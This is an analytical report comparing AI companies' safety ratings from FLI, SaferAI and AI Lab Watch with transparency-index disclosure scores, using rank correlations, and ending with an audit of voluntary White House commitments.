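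An FLI indicator is a heading under which FLI's staff collect facts about each company, unlike the yes-or-no questions in the transparency index. For the Summer 2026 edition, they gathered public material up to June 3, including model cards, research papers, test results and news reports. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblower protections, the independence of outside testers and the use of new models inside the company before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

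The staff then sent the evidence to seven outside reviewers. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain. FLI set no weights within a domain. In risk assessment, for example, one reviewer could treat the absence of human uplift trials (experiments on how much a model helps people do real harm) as decisive, while another could treat it as one gap among several. FLI asked for grades against absolute standards, so in principle all the companies could pass or all could fail.

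FLI converts the letters to numbers on the US grade scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is zero, with pluses and minuses in between. If three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C− in one domain, its score there would be the average of 3.0, 2.3 and 1.7, or 2.33. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. It also doesn't report how many reviewers graded each domain. If four reviewers graded a domain and one lowered a company's grade by a full letter, the domain score would fall by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. Differences of that size between companies or editions are therefore too small to interpret.

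### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Score | Change since Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | −0.03 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | −0.07 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
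| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | −0.24 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | −0.11 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | −0.52 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | −0.55 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | New | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *AI Safety Index* (2025) for Winter 2025 gave OpenAI a C+ with a score of 2.31. In FLI's later report, OpenAI scored 2.28. The report's table correctly lists this as a C, since a C+ requires 2.3, but one passage says C+. One reviewer could have caused the 0.03 difference. The panel also gained a new member, Robert Trager of Oxford, and FLI added two indicators on current harms, so the scores of the top three companies are best read as unchanged.

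The order at the top has been stable for longer than that. In the Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Google DeepMind's score has since risen by a quarter of a point, while Anthropic's score has barely changed.

Scores lower in the ranking have moved much more. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, although its grade for current harms fell. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in the five months between the two 2025 editions, then lost nearly all of that gain over the next seven months, a slightly larger fall than xAI's. DeepSeek publishes little about safety, so these swings more likely reflect how reviewers treat missing evidence than changes in its safety practice.

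Six of the eight companies graded in both editions received a lower grade for risk assessment in the later one. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from a B to a C+. Reviewers complained that companies defined dangerous abilities too narrowly, that none had run human uplift trials on the flagship models FLI examined, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. The grades don't show whether testing got worse or reviewers came to expect more as models became more dangerous.

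No company earned more than a D+ for existential safety. Fortune (2025) reported the same pattern in the Winter edition. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said at the time that reviewers found it "jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

### How much of a practice rating is a disclosure score

The table sorts all 37 indicators by their main source of evidence, which a reader can infer from FLI's definition of each. "Own statements" includes survey answers, published policies and research, and pledges a company has signed.

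| Domain | Indicators | Company's own statements | Outside tests of its models | Press, courts and public records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 29 | 4 | 4 |

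The four outside tests are standard sets of questions and tasks, run by groups such as Stanford and the Center for AI Safety. The last column lists safety incidents, military use, the company's record with whistleblowers, and its lobbying on AI laws. Some of the sorting is debatable, for example because outside testers sometimes publish their own findings and a company's charter is a legal document. But moving half a dozen doubtful cases would still leave a clear majority in the first column. If reviewers gave every indicator in a domain the same weight, a company's own statements would account for about 83% of its overall score and outside tests for about 7%.

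Only part of that 83% rewards openness for its own sake. A reviewer who reads a system card to find out whether a company tested if its models could help with biological weapons is using disclosure as evidence of practice, and a candid account of poor testing should earn a poor grade. In other cases FLI grades the disclosure itself. It does this in almost all of the information-sharing domain, in a risk indicator on how openly a company describes its elicitation, and in a governance indicator on how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public.

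Those explicit cases make little difference to the ranking. Without the information-sharing domain, nearly every company would score lower, but the top four and the bottom three would keep their places. Removing any other single domain would also leave the order of the top four unchanged. The larger problem is indirect dependence, where reviewers want to judge a company's practice but have little except the company's own account of it.

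Alibaba Cloud received an F for risk assessment, where reviewers found little or nothing to assess, but a C− for current harms, the only domain that uses outside tests. Its current harms grade was within a step of OpenAI's and Google's and well above Meta's, though Meta's low grade was due in large part to incidents, including a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety. FLI reports that Alibaba's test results were stronger than expected, and its models may behave better than its documents suggest. But the tests are easy to pass, and several reviewers regarded a pass as proof only of "basic functionality," so a good result does not show that Alibaba tests its models for rarer and more serious dangers.

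FLI admits that because companies control what they publish, reviewers struggle to tell poor transparency from poor strategy or implementation. It can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Unlike the buyers in Grossman's model, who can check a seller's statement afterward, FLI usually can't check a company's claims later.

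The reviewers also disagreed about how to treat silence. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies still received an F. Most reviewers treated silence as a bad sign, roughly as the skeptical buyer does in Milgrom's model. This is a reasonable way to press companies for information, but it gives a poor estimate of what companies that disclose little are doing.

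Candor can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only one to disclose when outside testing took place relative to internal use of new models, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. FLI now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. It makes no similar recommendation to Anthropic or Google, which had not disclosed the order of events. The penalty was small, since OpenAI still did best on risk assessment, but a cautious lawyer could see it as a reason to disclose less.

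The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The survey probably explains part of the pattern, because it lets a company supply facts that reviewers could not otherwise see, and FLI gives credit for answering. But companies with better practices also have more to report and more reason to reply. The survey alone could account for Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, but not for Google's lead over Alibaba of well over a point.

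eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore gives its business readers sensible advice: the scores do not certify how safely a model performs, and they are more useful for comparing how vendors govern themselves than for ranking products.

### FLI's interests and the case for its panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an advocacy group as well as a rater. On its home page, it describes itself as "fighting for a human future" and asks visitors to take action. Its views appear in some of its indicators. One gives companies credit for answering FLI's own survey. Another records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, though a company could reject a prohibition and still have excellent safeguards.

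These two indicators can have little effect on the ranking. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, a company that went from an F to an A on both would raise its domain score by 0.8. Its overall score would rise by only 0.13, which is less than the smallest gap among the top four, 0.27.

Other indicators leave more room for bias. One rewards leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, and another covers a company's positions on AI safety laws. Reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy and faulted OpenAI for opposing a California bill. Someone who thought the bill was badly drafted could reasonably have given the opposite grades. Mistral lost credit for playing down the dangers of advanced AI, so its last place partly reflects a disagreement about how large those dangers are. But it also did badly on outside tests and has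 no published safety framework, neither of which depends on FLI's outlook.

If a reader who doubts the existential risks altogether left out that domain, the top four would stay in the same order and Anthropic would rise from a C+ to a B−. This suggests that FLI's outlook affects how harsh the grades are more than it affects who leads.

FLI defends its ratings by saying that the reviewers, not FLI, assign the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. The panel includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Sharon Li of Wisconsin, who studies the reliability of AI systems; and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, who also directs a Beijing institute for AI safety. To help reviewers judge Chinese companies fairly, FLI gave them an account of Chinese regulation, under which companies have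 less reason to publish voluntary commitments.

These are real safeguards, but FLI picked both the reviewers and the indicators, and several reviewers are campaigners or hold strong public views. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organization that advocates AI regulation. David Krueger of Montreal, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment FLI published. A panel with more skeptics of catastrophic risk might well have graded less harshly, though the reviewers' views don't make their grades wrong. FLI has not published a comparison that would show how much the choice of panel affects the grades.

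*The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) highlights the reviewers' criticism of Anthropic, the company they ranked first, for "questionable military engagements," including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that such a use would not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. The reviewers' criticism is evidence against simple favoritism, but it also shows how unevenly they can apply an indicator, since they explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although several other companies in the index also seek defense work. Despite the criticism, Anthropic's grade for current harms rose from a C+ to a B−.

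### SaferAI's scores for written commitments

SaferAI has a narrower subject, since it now considers only companies' safety frameworks. For its first ratings, which Chow (2024) reported for TIME in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, it considered every public document a company had produced. Stelling and colleagues explain that the old method could favor large companies that publish a lot, and that a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended attempts to make its models misbehave, but outsiders could not tell whether it had continued the practice.

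The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths from chemical and biological weapons or as economic damage from hacking. Scorers give each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, with firm commitments ("we will") scoring higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). They then take a weighted average.

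| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analyzing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
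| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

These scores are for the frameworks in force in 2025, including Anthropic's May 2025 version, which a new one replaced in February 2026. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

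The median score is 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would reach 51%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting what others already do. Only Anthropic documents anything like an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies score zero on internal audit, although both are common at banks. No company scores above 10% on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and none reaches 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate.

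Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is too small to mean much. OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analyzing risks, and it would come first overall if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%. Raising a score from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to the total, so three such decisions could reverse the order. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so outsiders can challenge particular decisions, which they can't do with FLI's confidential grades.

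G42's third place calls for more caution. SaferAI helped the company, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The advice may have produced a better document, but the scoring relied on the same idea of a good framework as the advice did.

SaferAI gives firm commitments higher scores than vague ones, so it comes closer than the transparency index to separating hard disclosure from soft. But it still scores what companies have promised. SaferAI read only documents, though Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) presents the ratings as findings about practice. Stelling and colleagues say that a company with strong internal practices and a thin framework would score too low, while one that broke detailed promises would score too high. They also check whether a process exists, not whether it is good, so a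 company could get most of the points for setting a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch covered more kinds of evidence than SaferAI, but it was one person's work. Stein-Perlman (2025) sorted possible company actions into seven categories and scored seven companies from public information. He weighted the categories and the criteria within them by how much they mattered for safety and how informative they were.

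| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 44% | 29% | 34% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Preparing for models that scheme against their makers | 4% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Safety research | 70% | 52% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 14% | 4% | 9% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
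| Protecting models from theft | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning for dangerous abilities | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Simple average | 26% | 20% | 16% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The scores for information sharing and planning date from July 2025, and the others come from the site's last version. The bottom row does not use Stein-Perlman's weights, but its figures for Google (20%) and Meta (5%) match those that Stelling and colleagues quote as his overall scores.

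The category scores are more informative than the averages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score highest in categories where a company can publish something, such as research or test results. All the companies score near zero on protecting their models from theft. Companies seldom disclose how they protect their models, so FLI left out spending on such security. Stein-Perlman also set a very high standard, asking whether companies were preparing to withstand attacks by the world's most capable hackers.

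On the site, Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. He had been equally frank when he launched the scorecard. One reader replied to his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, that it was silly to derive a score from guesswork and asked what 37% or 50% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman had already answered a similar objection, saying the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. They probably were, as a guide to which details deserve attention. But he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect later models or policies.

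### Where the raters agree, and what they share

All three raters cover five companies. The table gives each company's score and, in brackets, its place among the five.

| Company | FLI, Summer 2026 | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 34% (1) | 26% (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 33% (2) | 16% (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3) | 20% (4) | 20% (2) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 21% (3) | 5% (4=) |
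| xAI | 0.65 (5) | 16% (5) | 5% (4=) |

Anthropic ranks first on every measure, and xAI ranks last or near last. Google's ranking varies the most. It scores well with AI Lab Watch, which gives credit for research and planning, and worse with SaferAI, which ignores research and marks companies down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary." SaferAI rewards Meta's framework for setting out specific scenarios in which a model could cause a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues regard the different rankings as complementary, because the raters measure different parts of safety practice.

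Scores from different raters are much less comparable than their rankings. FLI's reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, while SaferAI gave an earlier version 34%. Revisions to the framework may explain part of the difference, although one reviewer condemned the new version for weakening a promise to pause development. Most of the difference probably comes from the standards used, since SaferAI compares a young industry with others that have managed serious hazards for decades.

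The raters' agreement on the order of companies would be stronger evidence if they had worked separately. FLI's four indicators for safety frameworks are the same as SaferAI's four headings, and SaferAI supplied the evidence for them, though FLI's reviewers did their own grading. For its indicator on safety research, FLI started from AI Lab Watch's list of publications, then added later work and companies that Stein-Perlman had not covered. These five indicators would make up about a fifth of the overall score if reviewers weighted each domain's indicators equally. So FLI did not simply copy the other two raters, and Anthropic also leads in domains where FLI used neither of them, such as governance and current harms.

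A more important overlap is that all three depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. If Anthropic's documents gave too favorable a picture of its conduct, each rater would probably rate it too high, and their agreement would not expose the mistake.

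## Do disclosure scores track expert ratings? A comparison of the rankings

If companies that manage risk well also disclose more, as signaling theory predicts, a ranking by disclosure should resemble a ranking by expert rating. Eight companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index (FMTI) and the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Their rankings in the two indexes agree fairly well, but nearly all of the agreement comes from the same three companies leading both. The correlations in this section are new calculations from the published scores, not findings of either index.

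### Computing the correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items match. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which suits this comparison because one index counts points and the other averages letter grades. The method ranks the companies on each measure, takes the difference *d* between each company's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. With *n* companies and no ties, the formula is:

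*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around zero.

| Company | FMTI 2025 score | FMTI rank | FLI Summer 2026 score | FLI rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
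| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The ranks run from 1 to 8 among these companies only, so they leave out Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded but the transparency index did not. FLI also rates Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, while the transparency index scores their parent companies. The squared differences in rank add up to 18, so *ρ* is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79.

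Wan and colleagues give lower figures for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but using them would not change any rank. The correlation of the scores themselves, which takes the gaps between them into account, is 0.84. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because two unrelated rankings would produce a rank correlation of 0.79 or more less than 2% of the time.

### Agreement on the leaders, little on the rest

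Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the top three places on both indexes. If the order within the top three and within the bottom five were random, the correlation would still average 0.71. The actual figure is only slightly higher, so the order within the two groups adds very little to the correlation.

Among the five companies below the top three, the correlation is 0.20. Two random orderings of five companies match at least that well about 39% of the time. A customer choosing between Anthropic and Mistral would make the same choice with either index, but the choice between DeepSeek and Meta would depend on which index the customer used.

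DeepSeek accounts for half of the squared differences in rank. It ranks fourth on disclosure and seventh on practice, and without it the correlation would be 0.93. It leads Meta on disclosure by a single point, which a disputed scoring decision could easily reverse. If the two companies swapped places, the correlation would rise to 0.86. Leaving out Anthropic, which both indexes rank the same, would lower it to 0.68.

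| Comparison with the 2025 FMTI | Companies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, Summer 2026 | 8 | 0.79 |
| The same, with DeepSeek and Meta swapped on disclosure | 8 | 0.86 |
| The same, without DeepSeek | 7 | 0.93 |
| The same, without Anthropic | 7 | 0.68 |
| The same, without Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 5 | 0.20 |
| FLI, Winter 2025 | 7 | 0.71 |
| FLI, Summer 2025 | 6 | 0.71 |

The last two rows address a difference in timing. The transparency index covers models from May 2025, about a year before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) finished collecting evidence for its latest safety index. Companies released new models and rewrote their policies during that year, which could explain a mismatch between the two rankings. FLI's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) is the closest edition in time and shares six companies with the transparency index. For those six, the correlation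 with transparency scores is 0.71 in Summer 2025 and 0.77 in Summer 2026, so using ratings from nearer the time does not improve the match.

xAI explains much of the difference between editions. It came last on disclosure but fourth in both of FLI's 2025 editions. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 scores, however, only 0.19 points separated xAI from Alibaba at the bottom, so the order of the lower companies meant little. Among the four that the transparency index also covers (xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba), the two rankings ran somewhat in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.4.

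xAI's rating then fell in Summer 2026, which brought the two orders closer together. According to the Future of Life Institute, this was also the first time since the index began that xAI had not answered its survey. Some of the improved match may therefore come from xAI telling FLI less, and not from any change in how it manages risk.

### Which disclosures go with a good rating

A company's total on the transparency index combines very different subjects, but three groups of indicators can be compared separately using the published percentages. "Inputs" here covers how a company acquires data, the properties of that data, and computing. "After release" covers 33 of the 36 downstream indicators, because the paper gives no separate percentages for the other three.

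| Company, in FLI's order | Inputs (26) | Risks and built-in safeguards (10) | After release (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| Google | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Meta | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| *Correlation with FLI's overall scores* | *0.11* | *0.68* | *0.83* |

When companies tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and the correlation comes from those ranks.

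Openness about inputs has almost no relation to FLI's ratings. DeepSeek and Meta disclosed the most in this group, while OpenAI disclosed as little as xAI. DeepSeek ranks high on the transparency index partly because it disclosed facts such as how long its final training run took, what hardware it used, who supplied the computing power and how it divided that power among its teams. FLI grades none of this, and a developer can report its hardware accurately without having good safeguards.

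FLI's ratings most closely match the scores for disclosures about what happens after release, such as usage policies, monitoring and routes for reporting flaws. This is unsurprising because FLI's reviewers judge some of the same matters and read some of the same documents. The ten indicators on risks and safeguards seem closest to FLI's subject, but they match its ratings less well than the total score does. They separate the top three companies from the other five, but none of those five scores above two out of ten, so one point can move a company several places.

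The difference between 0.68 and 0.83 is too small to interpret with eight companies. The gap between inputs and the other two groups is more convincing because it has a clear cause. Anthropic and OpenAI lead on practice but disclose almost nothing about inputs.

### Do graders simply reward disclosure?

FLI's reviewers rely mostly on companies' own statements, so the overall correlation might exist only because both the transparency scores and FLI's grades depend on disclosure. If so, the transparency totals should correlate most strongly with FLI's information-sharing grades and least with its current-harms grades, which rely most on outside tests.

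| FLI domain, Summer 2026 | Correlation with FMTI totals, eight companies |
|---|---|
| Current harms | 0.91 |
| Governance and accountability | 0.83 |
| Existential safety | 0.82 |
| Information sharing | 0.75 |
| Risk assessment | 0.73 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.71 |

The transparency totals correlate at 0.91 with current-harms grades but only 0.75 with information-sharing grades. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that the totals track the grades only because reviewers reward openness. We would then expect the reverse, because a company can't raise its model's result on an outside test by publishing more.

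But the grades are too coarse to support much of a conclusion. In both domains, Anthropic comes first and OpenAI and Google tie behind it, so the difference between the two correlations comes entirely from the other five companies, which have low grades and several ties. DeepSeek received a D− in each domain. If reviewers had given it an F for current harms (one step lower) and a D for information sharing (one step higher), the correlations would have been 0.82 and 0.87 respectively, reversing the result.

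The domain names also make the contrast look sharper than it is. The current harms domain draws partly on companies' own statements, and the information sharing domain covers policy positions as well as openness. Two measures of openness can disagree without either being wrong if they cover different things.

The correlation of 0.82 for existential safety is less informative than its size suggests. Five of the eight companies received an F, so the grades do not rank those five against each other, and the correlation reflects only the gap between them and the leaders.

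### Companies with only one kind of score

The comparison leaves out the three companies with the highest disclosure scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, because FLI does not grade them. FLI does not grade Amazon or Midjourney either. The eight companies compared scored between 14 and 46, while IBM scored 95, so more than half of the disclosure scale is untested.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) leaves these companies out because it selects mainly for model ability, using the April 2026 Arena leaderboard and evidence of continued investment. It also included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The transparency index is meant to cover prominent developers of several kinds, including ones that sell specialized tools to businesses. Participation matters too, since Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) replied to FLI but not to the transparency team.

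The result could have been completely different if FLI had also graded IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, even with the other eight companies' scores unchanged.

| Where FLI might have placed the three companies | Correlation among 11 companies |
|---|---|
| In the top three places, in the same order as on disclosure | 0.92 |
| Between Google and Meta, in the same order | 0.67 |
| In the bottom three places | About −0.3 |

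Their high disclosure scores are a poor guide to which row is most likely. All three earned much of their lead by disclosing inputs, and among the other companies, input scores have almost no relation to FLI's ratings. None of the three is among the 12 companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded for SaferAI, and FLI gave companies without a framework a D− or an F on safety frameworks. The three would probably lose credit there and on existential safety, which together make up a third of FLI's overall score.

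However, a low grade for IBM wouldn't necessarily mean it was careless. Its model is smaller and cheaper than those at the frontier, so it has less reason to plan for models that could help someone build a biological weapon. IBM also earned nine of the ten transparency points for risks and safeguards, more than any company FLI graded. Expert ratings designed for frontier developers may not fairly test whether disclosure goes with good practice at companies like IBM.

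SaferAI's scores add Amazon, one of the missing companies, to the comparison. They also match the transparency index's period more closely, since they cover safety frameworks in force in 2025. Six companies have both a SaferAI score and a transparency score.

| Company | FMTI 2025 score | FMTI rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 |
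| Google | 41 | 2 | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 39 | 3 | 18% | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 4 | 33% | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 21% | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 14 | 6 | 16% | 6 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.54, and random orderings of six companies would have a correlation at least that high about 15% of the time. Anthropic comes first and xAI last in both rankings, but each of the four companies between them shifts by two places from one ranking to the other. Meta leads Google by one percentage point in SaferAI's ratings. If those two swapped places there, the correlation would be 0.71.

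The transparency index matches SaferAI's ratings less closely than FLI's, even though SaferAI grades documents and the index grades disclosure. SaferAI looks for firm commitments in a single document, while only one of the index's 100 points is for disclosing risk thresholds, so a company can publish a great deal and still have a vague framework. AI Lab Watch, the third expert rating, has a correlation of 0.81 with the index across six companies, with DeepSeek in place of Amazon. All three correlations are positive, but they aren't separate confirmations because they cover overlapping companies and draw on partly shared evidence.

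### What could produce a positive correlation

Signaling theory, the explanation most favorable to developers, fits the separation of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the rest. It also fits the pattern for inputs, provided that proprietary costs discourage even well-run companies from disclosing information about data and computing. Legitimacy theory, which predicts a weak or negative relation between disclosure scores and expert ratings, fits less well.

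Signaling theory is about actual practice, but the ratings measure only what reviewers could learn about it. A company that manages risk well in private but publishes little would score badly on both indexes and strengthen the correlation, even though its case contradicts the theory. A company that publishes a lot but manages risk badly could score well on both, with the same effect. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for safety practice. Google and OpenAI are among the three companies responsible for most of the correlation.

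Resources could also explain any link between disclosure scores and safety ratings. A company with lawyers, policy staff and safety researchers can write usage policies, answer questionnaires and run more tests. Overall company size doesn't fit this explanation well. Wan and colleagues classify four of the eight developers as established technology companies (Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI) and four as startups. The established companies average lower than the startups on both disclosure (28 points against 33) and FLI's scale (1.21 against 1.44). The number of people working on safety and policy would be a better measure of resources, but neither index reports it.

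The companies' rankings correspond more closely to their willingness to deal with raters than to their size. The four companies that answered FLI's survey lead its ranking, and the transparency index shows a similar pattern. Its top five among these companies are the three that wrote their own reports and the two, Anthropic and DeepSeek, that gave feedback on reports written by the index team, according to Wan and colleagues. Wan and colleagues also thank staff at Mistral and xAI, so those two companies had at least some contact with the team.

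Of the eight companies, only DeepSeek cooperated in this way with the transparency index but not with FLI, and its two rankings differ the most. Without the average gain from the response stage, DeepSeek would have scored about 22 and fallen below Meta and Alibaba, and the correlation would have been about 0.90.

Comparing companies within each group removes some of the effect of cooperation. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.8 among the four companies that answered FLI's survey and zero among the four that did not. With only four companies, a correlation of 0.8 or more arises by chance one time in six, so even among the companies that answered, there is only weak evidence that disclosure tracks practice. The zero correlation suggests that when a company does not answer, its disclosure score does little to predict how experts will rate it.

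## Checks on conduct: kept promises, outside tests and recorded incidents

Disclosure scores and expert ratings both rely mostly on what companies say about themselves, so agreement between them is weak evidence about conduct. Broken promises, government tests and recorded accidents depend less on companies' own accounts. If companies that disclose a lot also manage risk well, they should keep more of their promises and do better when outsiders test their models. They should also have fewer accidents, or at least admit them sooner.

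### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of flaws, to protect model weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies complied.

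In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on evidence available by the end of 2024. Two of the four authors, Klyman and Bommasani, also lead the transparency index, and the audit's method comes from the index. The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their 480 decisions, compared with 89.4% for the 2025 transparency index. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, a company could cite almost anything as evidence of "empowering trust and safety teams," one of the commitments.

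| Company | Signed | Score on the commitments | 2025 transparency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 35 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 46 |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 41 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | Not scored |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 39 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 31 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | 95 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 50% | Not scored |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | Not scored |
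| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | Not scored |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | Not scored |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | Not scored |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% each | Not scored |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | Not scored |

The paper's text gives Adobe's score as 37%, but its averages for the whole group and for the September signatories are consistent only with a score of 50%.

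Companies with higher transparency scores did not tend to score higher on the commitments. Across the six companies with both scores, the rank correlation is −0.26, mainly because IBM ranks first on transparency and last of the six on the commitments. Without IBM, it is 0.31. The 2024 transparency scores, which are closer in time to the audit, give a correlation of −0.38 for the same six companies. Six companies are too few to establish a negative relation, but these results don't support a positive one.

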